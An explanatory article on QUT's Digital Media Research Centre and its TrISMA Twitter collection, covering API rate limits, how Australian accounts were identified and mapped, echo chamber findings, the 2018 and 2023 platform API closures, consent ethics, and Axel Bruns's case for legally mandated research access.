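# The QUT Digital Media Research Centre and Access to Platform Data: TrISMA, the API Closures and the Case for Access by Law

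## What researchers could get from Twitter, and why TrISMA was built

Researchers at the Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC) at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia, study how people use digital media and how social media companies shape public communication. From 2014 QUT researchers led the Tracking Infrastructure for Social Media Analysis (TrISMA), a facility that several Australian universities shared. It identified Australian accounts on Twitter (now X) and collected their public posts. TrISMA depended on data channels that Twitter controlled. Platforms cut such channels back sharply in 2018 and again in 2023. DMRC researchers have since turned to data that volunteers share with them and have asked Australian governments to require platforms by law to open their data.

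Jean Burgess was the centre's director when it opened, as Research Professional News reported, and Daniel Angus is the director now. Axel Bruns, who led TrISMA, is a professor at the centre. He studies how news and political argument travel through social media. According to Bruns's *Curriculum Vitae*, he was president of the Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly body, from 2017 to 2019.

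### Requests and limits

Researchers who wanted tweets in bulk usually got them through Twitter's application programming interface (API), a channel through which a platform lets other people's software request its data, on the platform's terms. The researcher's program sends Twitter's server a short message specifying the data needed, such as an account's profile or recent tweets containing a certain word, along with a key that identifies who is asking. The server checks the key and how many requests have come from it lately, then sends back the data in a fixed format, with the text of each tweet and metadata such as its author and time.

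Bruns explains in *Big Social Data Approaches in Internet Studies* that this channel existed mainly to serve phone apps and programs such as Tweetdeck and Hootsuite, which people used to read and write tweets outside Twitter's own website. (The chapter came out in 2018, but its figures date from about 2015.) Twitter did not design the channel for research, but these apps needed to search for a word or follow a list of accounts, so researchers could do those things too.

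Rate limits cap how much data any one program can request. *Easy Data, Hard Data*, a 2015 chapter by Burgess and Bruns, describes Twitter's limits at the time. Twitter counted requests for profiles and past tweets in 15-minute windows, and a program that had used up its allowance had to wait for the next window. The API returned at most the latest 3,200 tweets for any one user or search term, so researchers could not get older tweets by waiting. A separate streaming API delivered new tweets matching a search as people posted them, up to one per cent of all tweets at that moment. Researchers had to pay for the firehose, the live stream of all public posts.

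Suppose, for illustration, that Twitter allowed 15 requests for follower lists in each 15-minute window, and that each request fetched one account's list. A researcher with a single key could then collect 1,440 lists a day. A study of 500 politicians would take less than nine hours. A study of four million accounts, roughly the number TrISMA had identified by early 2016, would take more than seven and a half years, and the earliest lists would be badly out of date by the end. Collecting every new tweet with a given hashtag, by contrast, requires only one streaming connection left running. Such limits made hashtag studies easy and a national study of follower lists close to impossible, without Twitter having to forbid it.

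The one per cent cap mattered less for most hashtags. Twitter put its worldwide volume in 2015 at 500 million tweets a day, so the cap was about 3,500 tweets a minute. But a researcher tracking a very busy event, or a long list of keywords, could exceed it and lose data. Twapperkeeper, the most popular early collection tool, did not alert users when this happened. A later tool from the University of Amsterdam recorded Twitter's alerts about missing tweets, so researchers could at least estimate the loss. Bruns concludes that much of the published work done with Twapperkeeper may have gaps its authors never knew about.

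Access had once been easier. In Twitter's early years, its support staff would lift the limits for developers and researchers who wrote in with a good reason, a practice known as whitelisting, which Twitter later ended. In April 2011 the company also forced Twapperkeeper.com to close its public service, through which researchers had been using each other's archives. The surviving version ran only on a researcher's own server, so scholars without one could not use it, and it became hard to check a colleague's results against the same data within the rules.

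### What a hashtag leaves out

In an invented exchange during a flood, Mia posts that water is over the bridge at Riverton and the road is closed, and adds the hashtag #qldfloods. Tom replies to ask whether the school has closed too, and Mia replies that it has. Priya replies to Mia's first post that she just drove across the bridge and the road is open. None of these replies includes the hashtag, because the writers are now talking to each other and don't need it. An hour later, Tom's brother passes the warning on to his followers with #qldfloods attached.

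A researcher who collects tweets tagged #qldfloods gets two of the five, the warning and the repeat. In that dataset, two people report a closed road and nobody disputes it.

*A Multi-Institutional Approach to 'Big Social Data'* (Bruns, 2019), the abstract of a talk from October 2018, compares this to hearing one side of a phone conversation. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because an eavesdropper hears everything one speaker says, whereas here Mia's answer to Tom is missing too.

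The collection also has no baseline. If the hashtag drew 20,000 tweets that day, the flood took up a tenth of Australian activity on Twitter if Australians posted 200,000 tweets in all, but only a hundredth if they posted two million. The hashtag dataset would be the same in both cases. Bruns's handbook chapter describes this problem in election research, where researchers could chart the growth in tweets from one campaign to the next without knowing whether a broad public had joined in or the same self-selecting few were tweeting more.

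A hashtag dataset also doesn't show whether the people using the hashtag follow one another, or whether they have a handful of followers or half a million. To find out, a researcher has to request the profile, recent tweets and follower list of every account in the dataset, and these requests are again subject to the 15-minute windows. Burgess and Bruns argue that this omission is serious because, outside crises, most people on Twitter read and answer the accounts they follow, with little use of hashtags.

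Burgess and Bruns also blame Twitter's limits for the narrowness of the whole field. They argue that researchers did "hashtag studies" because the API made them easy, then built tools suited to hashtag studies, which made other research even harder. This is plausible, but they rely on their knowledge of the field and do not count published studies by type. Both were also investigators on TrISMA, so they had an interest in this explanation. *Have We Even Solved the First 'Big Data Challenge?'*, a separate chapter, offers some support, as it also argues that rate limits on data collection affect the resulting analyses.

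Even within these limits, researchers could study more than hashtags. Bruns notes in the handbook chapter that the API also let them follow a chosen set of accounts, such as every candidate in an election, or collect tweets that linked to a particular website. These methods capture much that a hashtag misses, but they give no national baseline and become slow and laborious as the list of accounts grows.

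### Easy data, hard data and the price of the firehose

Burgess and Bruns call Twitter data "easy" or "hard" according to how difficult they are to get, not how difficult they are to analyse. Easy data are modestly sized sets of tweets that match a keyword over a short, recent period, with whatever metadata Twitter chooses to attach. Hard data are fuller collections that cover a long period, or metadata that easy sets lack, such as who follows whom.

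After whitelisting ended, anyone who needed more data had to buy it from a few resellers authorised by Twitter, chiefly Gnip and DataSift. Twitter bought Gnip in 2014 and announced early the next year that it would end its arrangement with DataSift, which gave Gnip a near-monopoly. These firms set their prices for large commercial clients. Burgess and Bruns, and Bruns writing alone, quote no actual price but agree that most publicly funded projects could not afford it. Gnip's customers also had to satisfy Twitter's rules on data use, which Gnip applied project by project and did not publish on its website. A buyer of the full firehose would also have needed systems to take in and store hundreds of millions of tweets a day, most of them irrelevant to a study of Australia.

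Two free routes to Twitter data helped few researchers. Twitter gave its archive to the US Library of Congress in 2010, but by mid-2015 researchers still could not use it. Twitter's 2014 data grants scheme received more than 1,300 applications and accepted six.

Burgess and Bruns describe the result as a "missing middle". Hard data was open to commercial researchers, a few rich laboratories, mostly in computer science and market research, and people with the technical skill to get partly around the limits. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and those at poorer universities generally, mostly made do with easy data.

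### A shared Australian facility

TrISMA was an attempt to fill that middle by pooling resources. In *Busy-ness as Usual*, a blog post from the project's first months, Bruns (2014) complained that most social media research relied on ad hoc tools and methods. He wanted standard infrastructure that researchers at several universities could use, so that they could compare results and work together. For Twitter, the eventual goal was a kind of "Australian firehose" that covered everyday talk as well as the usual political and disaster hashtags.

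Neither Twitter nor its resellers sold a stream of one country's tweets. The team therefore had to assemble one by identifying accounts that looked Australian from their profiles and collecting their public posts. In the flood example, this collection would include Tom's question and Priya's correction as well as the warning, provided the project had identified their accounts as Australian. It would also supply the day's total, which is the missing baseline. It would still omit a reply from someone in Auckland, and anything from the small share of accounts (about five per cent worldwide in 2013) whose owners had restricted their posts to approved followers.

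By 2018 the project was capturing an average of 1.3 million new tweets a day, about a quarter of one per cent of Twitter's worldwide daily figure from 2015. The volume of Australian tweets would therefore have fitted well under the streaming cap, but researchers had no way to request all Australian tweets from the API.

The Australian Research Council (ARC), the national funding agency, funded TrISMA through its Linkage Infrastructure, Equipment and Facilities scheme, which pays for equipment and facilities that institutions share. Sources differ on the amount. *Australian Twitter accounts hit 2.8 million* (2014), a QUT press release, describes a $710,000 grant from the ARC, and Bruns (2006) gives the same total in *Research*, a list of projects that he has kept adding to since. But the grant record in *Linkage Infrastructure, Equipment and Facilities*, from the Australian Research Data Commons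 (ARDC), puts the ARC's funding at $460,000 for June 2014 to December 2016.

The scheme's rules may explain why the two figures differ. For grants starting in 2017, the Australian Research Council (2015) would pay at most 75 per cent of a facility's direct cost, and the participating organisations had to contribute at least 25 per cent in cash. If similar rules applied to the 2014 round, $710,000 is probably the whole budget, with the partners contributing the other $250,000, or about 35 per cent. Neither QUT nor Bruns breaks the total down, so this is an inference. It is safer to say only that the ARC gave $460,000.

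The number of partners also varies between sources, probably mostly because more joined over time. In May 2014, Bruns named four universities (QUT, Curtin, Deakin and Swinburne) and the National Library of Australia. The press release that August has the same list. In his October 2018 talk, he mentioned seven universities and the library but didn't name the newcomers. QUT's project page lists two of the investigators at RMIT University in Melbourne, which was not a founding partner. RMIT may have joined later, or the two may have changed jobs.

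### Running it

Bruns's 2018 abstract describes how much work the arrangement took. The Twitter collection alone had passed 2.2 billion tweets, which were hard to gather, process and store. Twitter added to the difficulty by changing the API, documenting it thinly and leaving its terms of service vague. (Terms of service are the contract that sets what users, developers and researchers may do with a platform and its data.) The vagueness is a particular problem for a facility meant to share data among seven universities, because Twitter's terms barred researchers from publicly sharing their datasets with colleagues. Vague terms can leave it unclear whether access within a consortium counts as public sharing.

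Coordinating the members was a separate burden. Researchers at every member university could use the data, but somebody first had to make sure that each of them had ethics clearance and training. According to the handbook chapter, ethics boards commonly accept the collection of public tweets without each user's consent. But Bruns warns there that people may think of their tweets as fleeting, and that publishing a detailed profile of an ordinary user is often inappropriate. Clearance matters partly because such profiles are much easier to compile from a collection organised by account and running for years than from a week of #qldfloods tweets.

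The methods were also immature. In the handbook chapter, Bruns half-jokingly defines big data as anything that exceeds the 1,048,576 rows of an Excel spreadsheet, which an average day of TrISMA's tweets does. Scholars who had learned to analyse a hashtag on a laptop needed database and programming skills, and Bruns describes the techniques they were learning as still experimental. Joint training was therefore an ongoing task for the consortium.

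Reliability became more pressing as more projects came to rely on the facility. A failure in a shared national collection leaves the same gap in every project using it, whereas a failed hashtag collection affects only one study, and the API's limits on older tweets make the gap difficult to fill. The abstract gives no figures for outages or lost data. Infrastructure funding of this kind was also not meant to support a facility indefinitely, and the 2015 edition of the Australian Research Council's rules excluded maintenance and operating costs after a project's first year. TrISMA continued collecting after its grant ended in December 2016.

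## How TrISMA identified, mapped and tracked Australian accounts

Twitter offered no list of Australian accounts, so the TrISMA team made its own by checking every account in the world. The team could do this because Twitter gave each account a number and, until early 2016, assigned the numbers in order. A program could request the profile for each number in turn from the API without knowing who the users were.

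### Checking five billion numbers

The check took several months from late 2015. It started at 0 and stopped once the team found no accounts above about 4.93 billion. If it took five months, the software checked more than 30 million numbers a day. Of all the numbers checked, 1.38 billion, or 28 per cent, returned a profile. Some of the other numbers had belonged to accounts that no longer existed, and the team assumed that Twitter's engineers had reserved other blocks for testing. The Conversation's *First survey finds 2.8 million Twitter accounts in Australia* describes an earlier run that stopped a little past 2 billion.

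The team then ran three filters over the 1.38 billion profiles. The first checked the timezone the user had chosen. Twitter offered nine Australian settings, one for each state and territory and one for Lord Howe Island, and more than 1.8 million accounts used one of them. This filter would work badly in Europe, where several countries share a timezone. The second searched the free-text location field for Australia's 45 largest urban areas, the states and territories, and general terms such as "Oz" and "down under", and matched 2.45 million accounts. The third searched users' profile descriptions for the same terms and matched 555,000.

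An account was included if it passed any one of the filters. The three totals add up to about 4.8 million, but many accounts passed more than one filter, which left 3.72 million different accounts. The researchers call these accounts the Australian Twittersphere, and QUT now also uses the name for the collection of the accounts' tweets.

Place names caused most of the wrong matches. There is a Perth in Scotland, a Brisbane in California and a Sydney in Nova Scotia, and the Queensland city of Townsville shares its name with the setting of the cartoon *The Powerpuff Girls*. The team read through the first results and wrote exceptions for the common cases, but missed others. When it later grouped the best-connected accounts by who followed whom, it found one group of 974 from Victoria in Canada and another of 733 from Chile. Together they made up less than one per cent of the accounts in that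 analysis. These accounts stood out only because they followed each other, so the same analysis would not reveal an isolated wrong match, such as an "Australian living in London".

Missing accounts are harder to count. A user in Melbourne who set no timezone and gave the location as "Melbs" would not match, and neither would anyone with an empty profile. The team had no good alternative, as very few users shared GPS coordinates and Twitter did not publish IP addresses. As a check, the team compared its total of 3.72 million accounts with Australia's population. The total was equal to about 15 per cent of Australians, roughly in line with a 2016 survey of Twitter use. This is weak evidence that the count was accurate, because some people run several accounts and some accounts belong to companies or bots. The team acknowledged that its errors might cancel out.

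Nobody can repeat the exercise, because early in 2016 Twitter stopped numbering accounts in order and moved to much larger numbers. Trying every number worked when more than a quarter of them led to an account, but new accounts are spread so thinly over the larger range that almost every request would find nothing. The team could still recheck the profiles it had found, but it could not use this method to add anyone who joined after February 2016.

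### Who follows whom

The team also collected the list of accounts that each of the 3.72 million followed, to map which accounts follow which others (a follower network). It did not need to request their followers separately, because if Tom follows Mia, Tom's list already includes her. The work took several months. With a single key it would have taken years, so the team must have had many keys or higher limits. The first lists were months old by the time the team collected the last.

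The lists contained 720 million connections, of which 167 million ran from one Australian account to another. Those 167 million led to only 2.4 million accounts, so about 1.3 million of the accounts on the list had no visible Australian follower.

Mapping the whole network required too much computing power, so the team kept only the 255,000 accounts with at least 1,000 connections worldwide (followers plus accounts followed). These made up 6.9 per cent of the accounts, but they had 37 per cent of the connections within the network and posted nearly 44 per cent of the tweets in early 2017. Counting connections worldwide kept Australians in the map whose connections were mostly overseas, such as fans of American sport.

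An algorithm called Force Atlas 2 drew the map. It treats accounts as objects that repel each other and connections as springs that pull them together, then moves the accounts until the forces roughly balance. Accounts with many connections among them end up close together.

A second algorithm, the Louvain method, sorted the accounts into clusters. It starts with each account in its own cluster, then moves an account into a neighbour's cluster if this increases the share of connections that fall inside clusters, compared with what chance would produce. When no move helps, it treats each cluster as a single account and repeats the process. A resolution setting determines whether the result is a few large clusters or many small ones. The two algorithms' results mostly matched, so the groupings are unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. However, both used the same connections, so errors in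 the data could have affected both results.

The researchers labelled each cluster after reading the profiles of its 100 best-connected accounts to find out what they had in common. The QUT Social Media Research Group's *Twittersphere* (2018) gives the main results. Teen culture was the largest cluster, with 61,000 accounts. It was followed by "aspirational" accounts, such as life coaches and self-declared social media gurus, with 26,000, sport with 25,000, and technologists and other early internet enthusiasts with 17,000. Politics had only about 13,000, including 1,500 in a separate hard-right cluster, but these accounts posted far more than most.

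Shared interests shaped the clusters more than geography did. The main clusters that the team labelled with a state or territory together had about 17,000 accounts, under 7 per cent of the map. But this finding covers only well-connected accounts. Location could matter more among the 93 per cent of accounts that the map leaves out, since someone who follows 40 people may know most of them offline. Clusters based on an interest can also reflect location, since Australian rules football and rugby league are popular in different states.

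### Testing for echo chambers

Bruns, in *Echo Chamber?*, used the map to test the common fear that people on social media hear only from their own side. He defines an echo chamber as a group whose members connect with each other and exclude outsiders. In a filter bubble, members may follow all sorts of people but mostly interact with each other. For each cluster, he counted the connections that led to accounts outside it (E) and inside it (I), and combined them in a standard measure:

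E-I Index = (E − I) / (E + I)

A cluster's score ranges from −1, when its members follow only each other, to +1, when they follow only accounts outside the cluster. A cluster with 600 connections inside and 400 outside scores −0.2.

Of the 50 largest clusters, all but four scored near or above zero for following. The exceptions were the fine food cluster, the pornography cluster and two teen culture clusters. Most of the busiest clusters were more inward-looking in their mentions and retweets. The computer games cluster scored −0.577, so about 79 per cent of its interactions stayed inside the cluster. The main left-wing and right-wing clusters scored −0.196 and −0.255 for retweets, so about 60 and 63 per cent of their retweets stayed inside. Bruns concludes there is little evidence of echo chambers or filter bubbles in the Australian Twittersphere, at least among its best-connected accounts.

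This depends on how to read a score of zero. If members of a cluster with one per cent of the accounts followed others at random, the cluster would score about +0.98, so a score of zero shows a strong preference for the group. Bruns accepts this, but replies that if half of a cluster's connections lead elsewhere, new information can easily get in. That is a good answer to the claim that these groups are sealed off, but it doesn't show that members encounter opposing views, because a left-wing account that follows a cricket team has also made an outside connection. The scores also change with the resolution setting. When Bruns used larger clusters, the political cluster scored −0.417 for interactions, which means about 71 per cent of them were inside the cluster.

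In *Are we always in strife?*, another study of the Australian Twittersphere, Nasim (2022) describes echo chambers as places where "only one side of an argument is entertained" and says they often form online. The two positions are compatible, because by that definition a group could have many outside connections and still be an echo chamber on a contentious issue.

The data also let researchers measure what hashtag studies miss. In *One Day in the Life of a National Twittersphere*, Bruns and Moon counted everything the listed accounts posted on 22 March 2017, a Wednesday they chose because no major event dominated it. They found 1,294,569 tweets from 176,737 accounts. Only 23 per cent of the tweets had a hashtag, although 41 per cent of the accounts used one at least once that day. The four leading political hashtags accounted for nearly 44 per cent of tweets with any of the top 25 hashtags,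 but only 2 per cent of all tweets. A researcher who looked only at popular hashtags would have greatly overestimated how much Australians tweeted about politics.

### Three collections and a gap

In early 2018 the QUT Digital Observatory, a research data service that the DMRC set up with QUT's Institute for Future Environments, took over tracking tweets. The Observatory's *About the Australian Twittersphere* (2024) divides the tweets into three collections. The "2016" collection was TrISMA's own and stopped in May 2017 when the project ended. The "2018" collection ran from about March to December 2018. The "2019" collection started with a new collector in November 2018 and ran until Twitter closed the API in July 2023.

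| Collection | Period | Tweets per month (average) | Active accounts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | August 2016 to April 2017 | 37 million | 550,922 |
| 2018 | March to December 2018 | 22 million | 307,856 |
| 2019, original list | November 2018 to November 2020 | 23 million | 317,760 at the start, 231,176 at the end |
| 2019, first update | December 2020 to October 2021 | 39 million | 442,586 |
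| 2019, second update | October 2021 to June 2023 | 39 million | 445,806 |

Nobody was collecting tweets live between May 2017 and March 2018, a period that included the national postal survey on same-sex marriage. The later collector filled part of the gap by fetching older tweets through the API. If it fetched each account's latest 3,200 tweets in November 2018, the record would still be incomplete for any account that had averaged more than about six a day since May 2017. Accounts in the main politics cluster averaged more than eight a day in early 2017, so political debate is probably among the worst affected topics.

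In December 2020, monthly tweets jumped by 70 per cent, from about 23 million to 39 million, because the Observatory updated its list of accounts. Until then it had followed accounts from the 2016 list. People who left Twitter dropped out of the figures and new users weren't added, so the number of active accounts fell by 27 per cent in two years. The raw totals could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that Australians had lost interest in Twitter and then suddenly returned.

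Dividing tweets by active accounts removes most of the jump. Active accounts posted an average of about 84 tweets a month before the update (using the midpoint of the two figures for the old list) and about 88 after it. A more careful study would compare only accounts that were on both lists. The Observatory has published the rules it used from December 2020 to decide which accounts counted as Australian.

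### Conflicting totals

According to the Observatory, TrISMA classified about 530,000 accounts as Australian in 2016, a seventh of the 3.72 million on the map. Bruns and Moon, however, describe TrISMA as tracking all 3.7 million. The Observatory's own figures support Bruns and Moon's account, because the 2016 collection averaged 550,922 active accounts a month, which is more than 530,000.

The lower number probably describes the shorter list that the Observatory took over. In April 2018, the QUT Social Media Research Group wrote that it was tracking "some 500,000" accounts. Shortening the list would have made sense, as most of the 3.72 million accounts rarely or never posted. But the number of active accounts fell by 44 per cent between the 2016 and 2018 collections, much faster than in the following two years. Either the cut also removed accounts that were still posting, or the new collection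 missed some of their tweets.

The tweet totals also differ. Bruns gave 2.2 billion in October 2018. ARDC's *National Australian Twitter Collection*, the record of a $50,000 project in 2019 to plan a permanent national resource, gives about 3 billion. QUT Digital Observatory's *Australian Twittersphere* (2024) gives just over 1.9 billion, from more than one million accounts, even though collection had continued for four more years.

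The three totals can't all describe the same archive as it grew. The Observatory's monthly averages from March 2018 to June 2023 add up to a little under 2 billion tweets, so its total of 1.9 billion probably covers mainly tweets it collected itself. The two larger totals probably include TrISMA's earlier tweets. New collection can't fully account for the increase from 2.2 to 3 billion in nine months, since even 1.3 million tweets a day would have added less than 400 million. The 3 billion figure may include more old tweets or count some twice, but the ARDC does not explain it. The 1.9 billion figure is the most useful now because it describes the archive that researchers can apply to use.

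### The end of collection

The Observatory's access became unreliable in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Fleet, in *Exploring the Australian Twittersphere without diving in*, recounts how the company ended its free academic access in the first half of 2023 and introduced paid tiers. A parallel collection at the University of Melbourne stopped on 21 April, according to the Australian Internet Observatory. QUT's continued until early July, when Twitter revoked its access, and the last reliable data are from 30 June 2023. (The official dataset record gives 30 June 2024, which is probably a typing error.)

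Fleet puts the price of the "Pro" tier at about US$5,000 a month for one million tweets, which the Australian collection took in every 18 hours or so. If the price rose in proportion to volume, the collection's 39 million tweets a month would have cost US$195,000 a month, or about US$2.3 million a year. This is a rough estimate, because Twitter might have charged a large customer less per tweet. At that price, the ARC's whole A$460,000 grant for TrISMA would have paid for less than two and a half months, even if the Australian dollar had been worth as much as the US dollar.

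### Using the archive without the users' consent

Researchers can still use the data QUT collected. The QUT Digital Observatory considers each project separately and gives raw tweets only to researchers with ethics clearance. Those with an exemption from ethics review can request aggregate data. The Observatory's *Using our services* adds that anyone who intends to publish findings also needs approval. Before a project goes ahead, staff may check whether it is feasible by running a first count, such as the number of tweets that contain a certain hashtag.

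Anyone who only wants to explore the data can search aggregates through the Language Data Commons of Australia, an archive of language data. As Fleet explains, these give counts over time of single words, three-word phrases (with or without emojis), hashtags and linked websites, and leave out rare items. They contain no individual tweets or user names. A researcher could use them to see when Australians started writing about a flood, but would need the raw data to follow a conversation, such as by connecting Priya's correction with Mia's warning about the bridge.

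In 2020 the QUT Digital Observatory tried another way of sharing data. Its *100 days of COVID-19 in the Australian Twittersphere* consists of 2.8 million tweet IDs without the text, which researchers had to request from Twitter themselves. This gives Twitter users some control, since Twitter doesn't return tweets they have deleted. But the published query selected only tweets with at least one hashtag, so the dataset leaves out tweets without hashtags, a gap TrISMA set out to avoid. The dataset also became much less useful once Twitter ended free academic access.

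The people whose tweets are in the archive never agreed to have them collected. TrISMA listed them because of a timezone or a few words in their profiles. Williams, Burnap and colleagues, in *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research*, report that more than four in five social media users expect researchers to ask for their consent, and nine in ten expect anonymity before publication. The lack of consent is a bigger problem for TrISMA than for a hashtag study, because someone who adds #qldfloods to a tweet is trying to reach strangers, whereas TrISMA also kept years of replies between friends.

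The projects offered safeguards instead of consent. In *E-Cigarette Advocates on Twitter*, a study of 4,432 tweets about vaping, McCausland, Maycock and colleagues (2020) explain that TrISMA did not collect direct messages or tweets from private accounts, and that only accredited researchers could use its database. Their university's ethics committee approved the study. The QUT Digital Observatory also has ethics approval to act as custodian of the data it collects.

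These measures limit who can see the tweets but don't guarantee anonymity in print. McCausland and colleagues quote several tweets in full, including one from an apparently ordinary customer thanking a shop. They leave out the customer's name, but anyone could have found it by pasting the text into Twitter's search box.

Asking 3.72 million account holders for consent was never practical, and an archive of only those who agreed would not have provided a national baseline. These are reasonable grounds for collecting posts without consent, but not for quoting them without it, because a researcher who wants to quote a dozen people can ask them or paraphrase.

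## How platforms cut access, and what Bruns argued

Five years before Twitter cut off the Australian collection, researchers lost much of their access to Facebook and Instagram.

### What closed in 2018

On 17 March 2018, *The Guardian* published an investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had obtained information on up to 87 million Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built as a Facebook app. The quiz used Facebook's API to collect data on the people who took it and on their friends. Cambridge Analytica wanted the data to aim political messages at particular kinds of voters. As *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021) points out, such data could reveal a person's race, religion, wealth and political party.

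Facebook said that Kogan had obtained the data through the proper channels and had broken its rules only by passing the data on. Kogan replied that he had built the app for Cambridge Analytica, not as a university researcher.

On 4 April Facebook closed Instagram's public API, which it had planned to retire on 31 July. The same day, without warning, it cut back the parts of its own API that supplied data on pages, groups and events. Those parts were researchers' main source of data on public activity, such as the posts on a politician's page. Netvizz, a widely used research tool that Bernhard Rieder had built at the University of Amsterdam, then failed a new Facebook review. Facebook didn't explain why, and Rieder stepped back from the project.

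Twitter followed in July. Getting an API key had been fairly simple, but developers now had to describe in detail how they would use the data. Twitter also refused to renew the academic licence of Texifter, a company that sold old tweets to researchers. Texifter's chief executive said Twitter would accept only business uses and had made the price prohibitive. The service closed on 30 September.

Twitter's changes were much milder than Facebook's. The main academic tool for collecting tweets still worked, and QUT went on collecting Australian tweets.

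### The case against the platforms

Axel Bruns argued in his 2019 article *After the ‘APIcalypse’* (his term for these cuts) that the platforms had used the scandal to escape critical research. He wrote openly as an activist for data access. His argument has three premises.

One premise is that the cuts hurt researchers more than the people they were meant to stop. Bruns writes that well-funded political firms could "presumably" still buy data from resellers or scrape it, which means using software to collect data from the pages a platform shows its users, without its API. He gives no example of a firm that did either. Few university researchers could afford to buy the data, and scraping put them at legal risk. Resellers mostly sold public posts, whereas Kogan's quiz had collected personal profiles, so tighter API rules could well stop someone like him. The premise is more convincing for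 public pages, because closing off that data did little to prevent another leak of profiles.

Bruns next argues that the platforms' alternatives were too narrow. In 2018 Twitter offered funding and data for research on the "health" of its platform, and chose two of more than 230 proposals, a success rate of under 1 per cent. The rate for its earlier data grants was even lower, while most national research councils accept a considerably larger share. But Twitter had announced both schemes before the scandal, so neither was a replacement for the access that was lost afterwards. The low rates also don't show that Twitter favoured flattering research, since its 2018 call was partly a response to criticism over abuse and hate speech.

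Bruns's better example is Social Science One, through which Facebook offered data to researchers after the scandal. Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford ran it, with money from seven American foundations. Its first call invited proposals on social media and democracy, but barred applicants from investigating Facebook's internal policies, decisions or product development. It also ruled out advocacy, journalism and the investigation of individuals. Researchers could study how far a false story had spread, but perhaps not whether a change Facebook had made to its product helped it spread.

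Each proposal went through peer review and then a separate ethics and privacy review. King and Persily made the final decision, based partly on confidential information from Facebook, and could reject a proposal that had passed both reviews. Bruns found no way for applicants to appeal.

The last premise is that the companies used the scandal to deflect scrutiny. Facebook's first statement singled out Kogan and his university post, which drew attention away from its own business of selling targeted advertising. Bruns also cites a *New York Times* investigation that found Facebook had hired a political consultancy to discredit its critics. In early 2019, Facebook changed its page code in a way that disabled a browser plugin from ProPublica, a news organisation. Volunteers had installed the plugin to record the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was keeping people's information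 safe.

### Did they mean to shut researchers out?

This shows that the closures damaged research and that the companies stood to gain from less of it. It is harder to establish whether they closed the APIs for that reason, because privacy concerns, money and caution could each have led to much the same result.

The privacy case is serious. Kogan had legitimate access, and once the data had left Facebook, the company could do little to control where they went. An API that gives the same data to anyone who registers will sooner or later give them to someone who breaks the rules. In a 2019 reply to Bruns, Cornelius Puschmann, a media researcher in Hamburg, described a "Wild West" in which academics had compiled huge datasets with few constraints, not always in the public interest. He thought partnerships with companies could protect users better and make results easier to reproduce. The year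 before, he and Bruns had both signed an open letter criticising the closures.

King and Persily defended their model on practical grounds, in a paper that Bruns quotes at length. Independent academics could publish what they liked but lacked the data to say much, while those working inside a company had the data but needed its permission to publish. Under Social Science One, researchers would get data and publish without Facebook's approval, while a trusted third party who knew the company's secrets decided which projects were safe to support. King and Persily advised researchers to choose questions that were useful to the company or did not affect its interests. They accepted that some bad news would come out, but thought few companies would help with research designed solely to judge their own conduct.

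They were probably right about what Facebook would agree to voluntarily. But this is also the model's main weakness, since the company's conduct is one of the things the public most needs outsiders to study. The veto is easier to defend, because someone who knows about a confidential lawsuit may be unable to explain why a project should not go ahead. Puschmann's explanation is that the founders of such a young body wanted to ensure that researchers from around the world were represented. Neither reason required giving the two chairs the final decision with no independent check.

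Money explains what happened to Texifter better than privacy does. If its chief executive's account is right, Twitter was willing to sell tweets to businesses but not to universities, and tweets are no more private when a university holds them than when an advertiser does. Clavert (2024), a historian, also calls the scandal an excuse, but he says Facebook had begun to restrict access for commercial reasons in 2015, as LinkedIn did that year. Instagram's API was already due to close, which also fits a commercial explanation.

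Some of Bruns's own evidence suggests that the platforms were more cautious than hostile. He quotes Justin Littman of Stanford, who thought that companies saw academic research as a liability and found it "easier to say no" than to work out how to handle it. In *Pushed towards Dysfunction* (2018), the abstract of an earlier talk, Bruns had argued that wider access was in the platforms' interest, because tight limits drove researchers towards the angriest hashtags and made social media look worse than it was. His study of the Australian Twittersphere, an example of what wider access makes possible, found little evidence of echo chambers, so a company concerned only with its image would have had some reason to allow more such work.

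Bruns also concedes that platforms are divided internally. Staff who fight spam and disinformation may welcome researchers' methods, while executives worry about embarrassing findings. If so, a decision could have had several motives, and Bruns had no internal documents showing which one prevailed. He hedges, writing at one point that the companies' strategies undermined research "by accident or design". The evidence supports the more modest claim that the scandal gave companies a convenient justification for cuts that also served their commercial interests.

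His case for reform doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a company that can end research access at will may do so for any reason, and researchers lose the data regardless. *The Post-API Age of Social Media Data Access* (Freelon, Monzer and colleagues, 2024) traces nearly 20 years of access, compares what six platforms now offer, and treats Meta's 2018 closures as the turning point. But according to a summary, the paper attributes changes in access to scandals, regulation, new leadership and commercial pressure, not to any single motive.

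### The research API that Twitter opened and closed

Bruns had already proposed an alternative when he wrote the article. In April 2018, he and researchers from several countries, including Jean Burgess of the DMRC, published *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, the open letter that Puschmann signed. They asked platforms to build a separate API for research and open it to any university researcher whose project had ethics approval. Platforms would not select projects by topic, but their terms would require research in the public interest and forbid passing data to firms like Cambridge Analytica. The signatories also wanted permission to share data through secure repositories, so that others could check their results, and more openness between platforms and researchers.

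This would have removed the selection problem, but it relied heavily on universities to protect privacy. The letter claims universities can be trusted to manage research ethics "with great care and nuance". Yet in 2014 Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without their informed consent. A ban on passing data on would not have been new, since Facebook said Kogan had broken such a rule. Ethics approval would at least have given a second institution some responsibility for what happened to the data.

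In the 2019 article, Bruns thought the major platforms were unlikely to offer a research API unless someone forced them to. In January 2021, without being forced to, Twitter opened a free academic API that let approved researchers collect 10 million tweets a month and search back to 2006. That monthly limit was about a quarter of what the Australian collection was gathering by then.

*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the new API and found that it delivered very good samples. However, old tweets gradually vanished from it, so two researchers who ran the same search a year apart would get different results. Profile details and follower lists also changed over time. The API couldn't show who had followed whom in the past, so a researcher who wanted to study the network as it was during a 2019 election needed data collected in 2019.

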